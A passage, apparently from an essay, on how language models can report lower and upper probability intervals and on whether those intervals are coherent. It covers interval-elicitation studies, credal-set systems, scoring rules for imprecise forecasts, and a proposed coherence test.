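A language model may not have a precise probability for each event. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) remarks that a language model has no single probability for an answer. Different ways of asking can produce different numbers, and a test that requires one number each time cannot distinguish an unstable opinion from a vague one.

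### Asking for intervals

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a lower and an upper probability for each possible answer to a question, to separate ambiguity in the question from the model's lack of knowledge. They also gave GPT-5 mini a puzzle about transforming strings of letters. As the model saw more examples and made fewer mistakes, the uncertainty calculated from these intervals fell, while an ordinary confidence score still showed high uncertainty. On standard question sets, the interval method ranked best on average among ten methods for telling right answers from wrong ones.

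Yang and colleagues did not test whether the intervals were coherent. Their program checks that the lower probabilities add up to at most 1, and asks again if they do not. If exactly one answer is correct, this removes sure losses from buying bets on the answers, so the published intervals cannot show how often a model would have incurred one. It doesn't remove incoherence. Suppose a model gives these intervals for three answers, of which exactly one is correct:

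| Answer | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The lower probabilities add up to 0.8, so the intervals pass the check. But an agent that will pay 0.3 for Y and 0.2 for Z has in effect agreed to sell X at any price above 0.5, so its upper probability of 0.9 for X is too high. The check also assumes that only one answer can be correct. If a question is ambiguous, an agent that is sure two answers are correct could reasonably pay almost 1 for a bet on each.

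In another prompt, they ask for the most the model would pay for a bet on each answer and require these prices to add up to exactly 1. The bettor at the urn would name 0.3, 0 and 0, so this requirement would force her to replace her buying prices with precise ones.

Some systems produce intervals that are coherent by design. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) adds several small trained modules, called adapters, to one language model and forms a credal set from the distributions they produce. The system commits to an answer only if no distribution in the set could favour a different answer. The lowest probabilities over a set of distributions are always coherent, as *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) also notes for lower probabilities learned from sample predictions. Testing such intervals for coherence would therefore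 reveal only programming errors, and the individual distributions may still be badly wrong.

Training a model to report intervals honestly is harder than training it to report probabilities honestly. A forecaster rewarded by the Brier score gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) discusses impossibility results showing that deterministic scoring rules cannot create the same incentive for sets of probabilities, and proposes a way around them.

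None of these studies measures how often a language model avoids sure loss but is incoherent. To test for this, a researcher could choose two mutually exclusive events, X and Y, and ask a model in separate sessions for the most it would pay for bets on X, on Y and on "X or Y", letting it decline to sell. If the model answered 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and kept to those limits after seeing all three together, it would be incoherent but still avoid sure loss.
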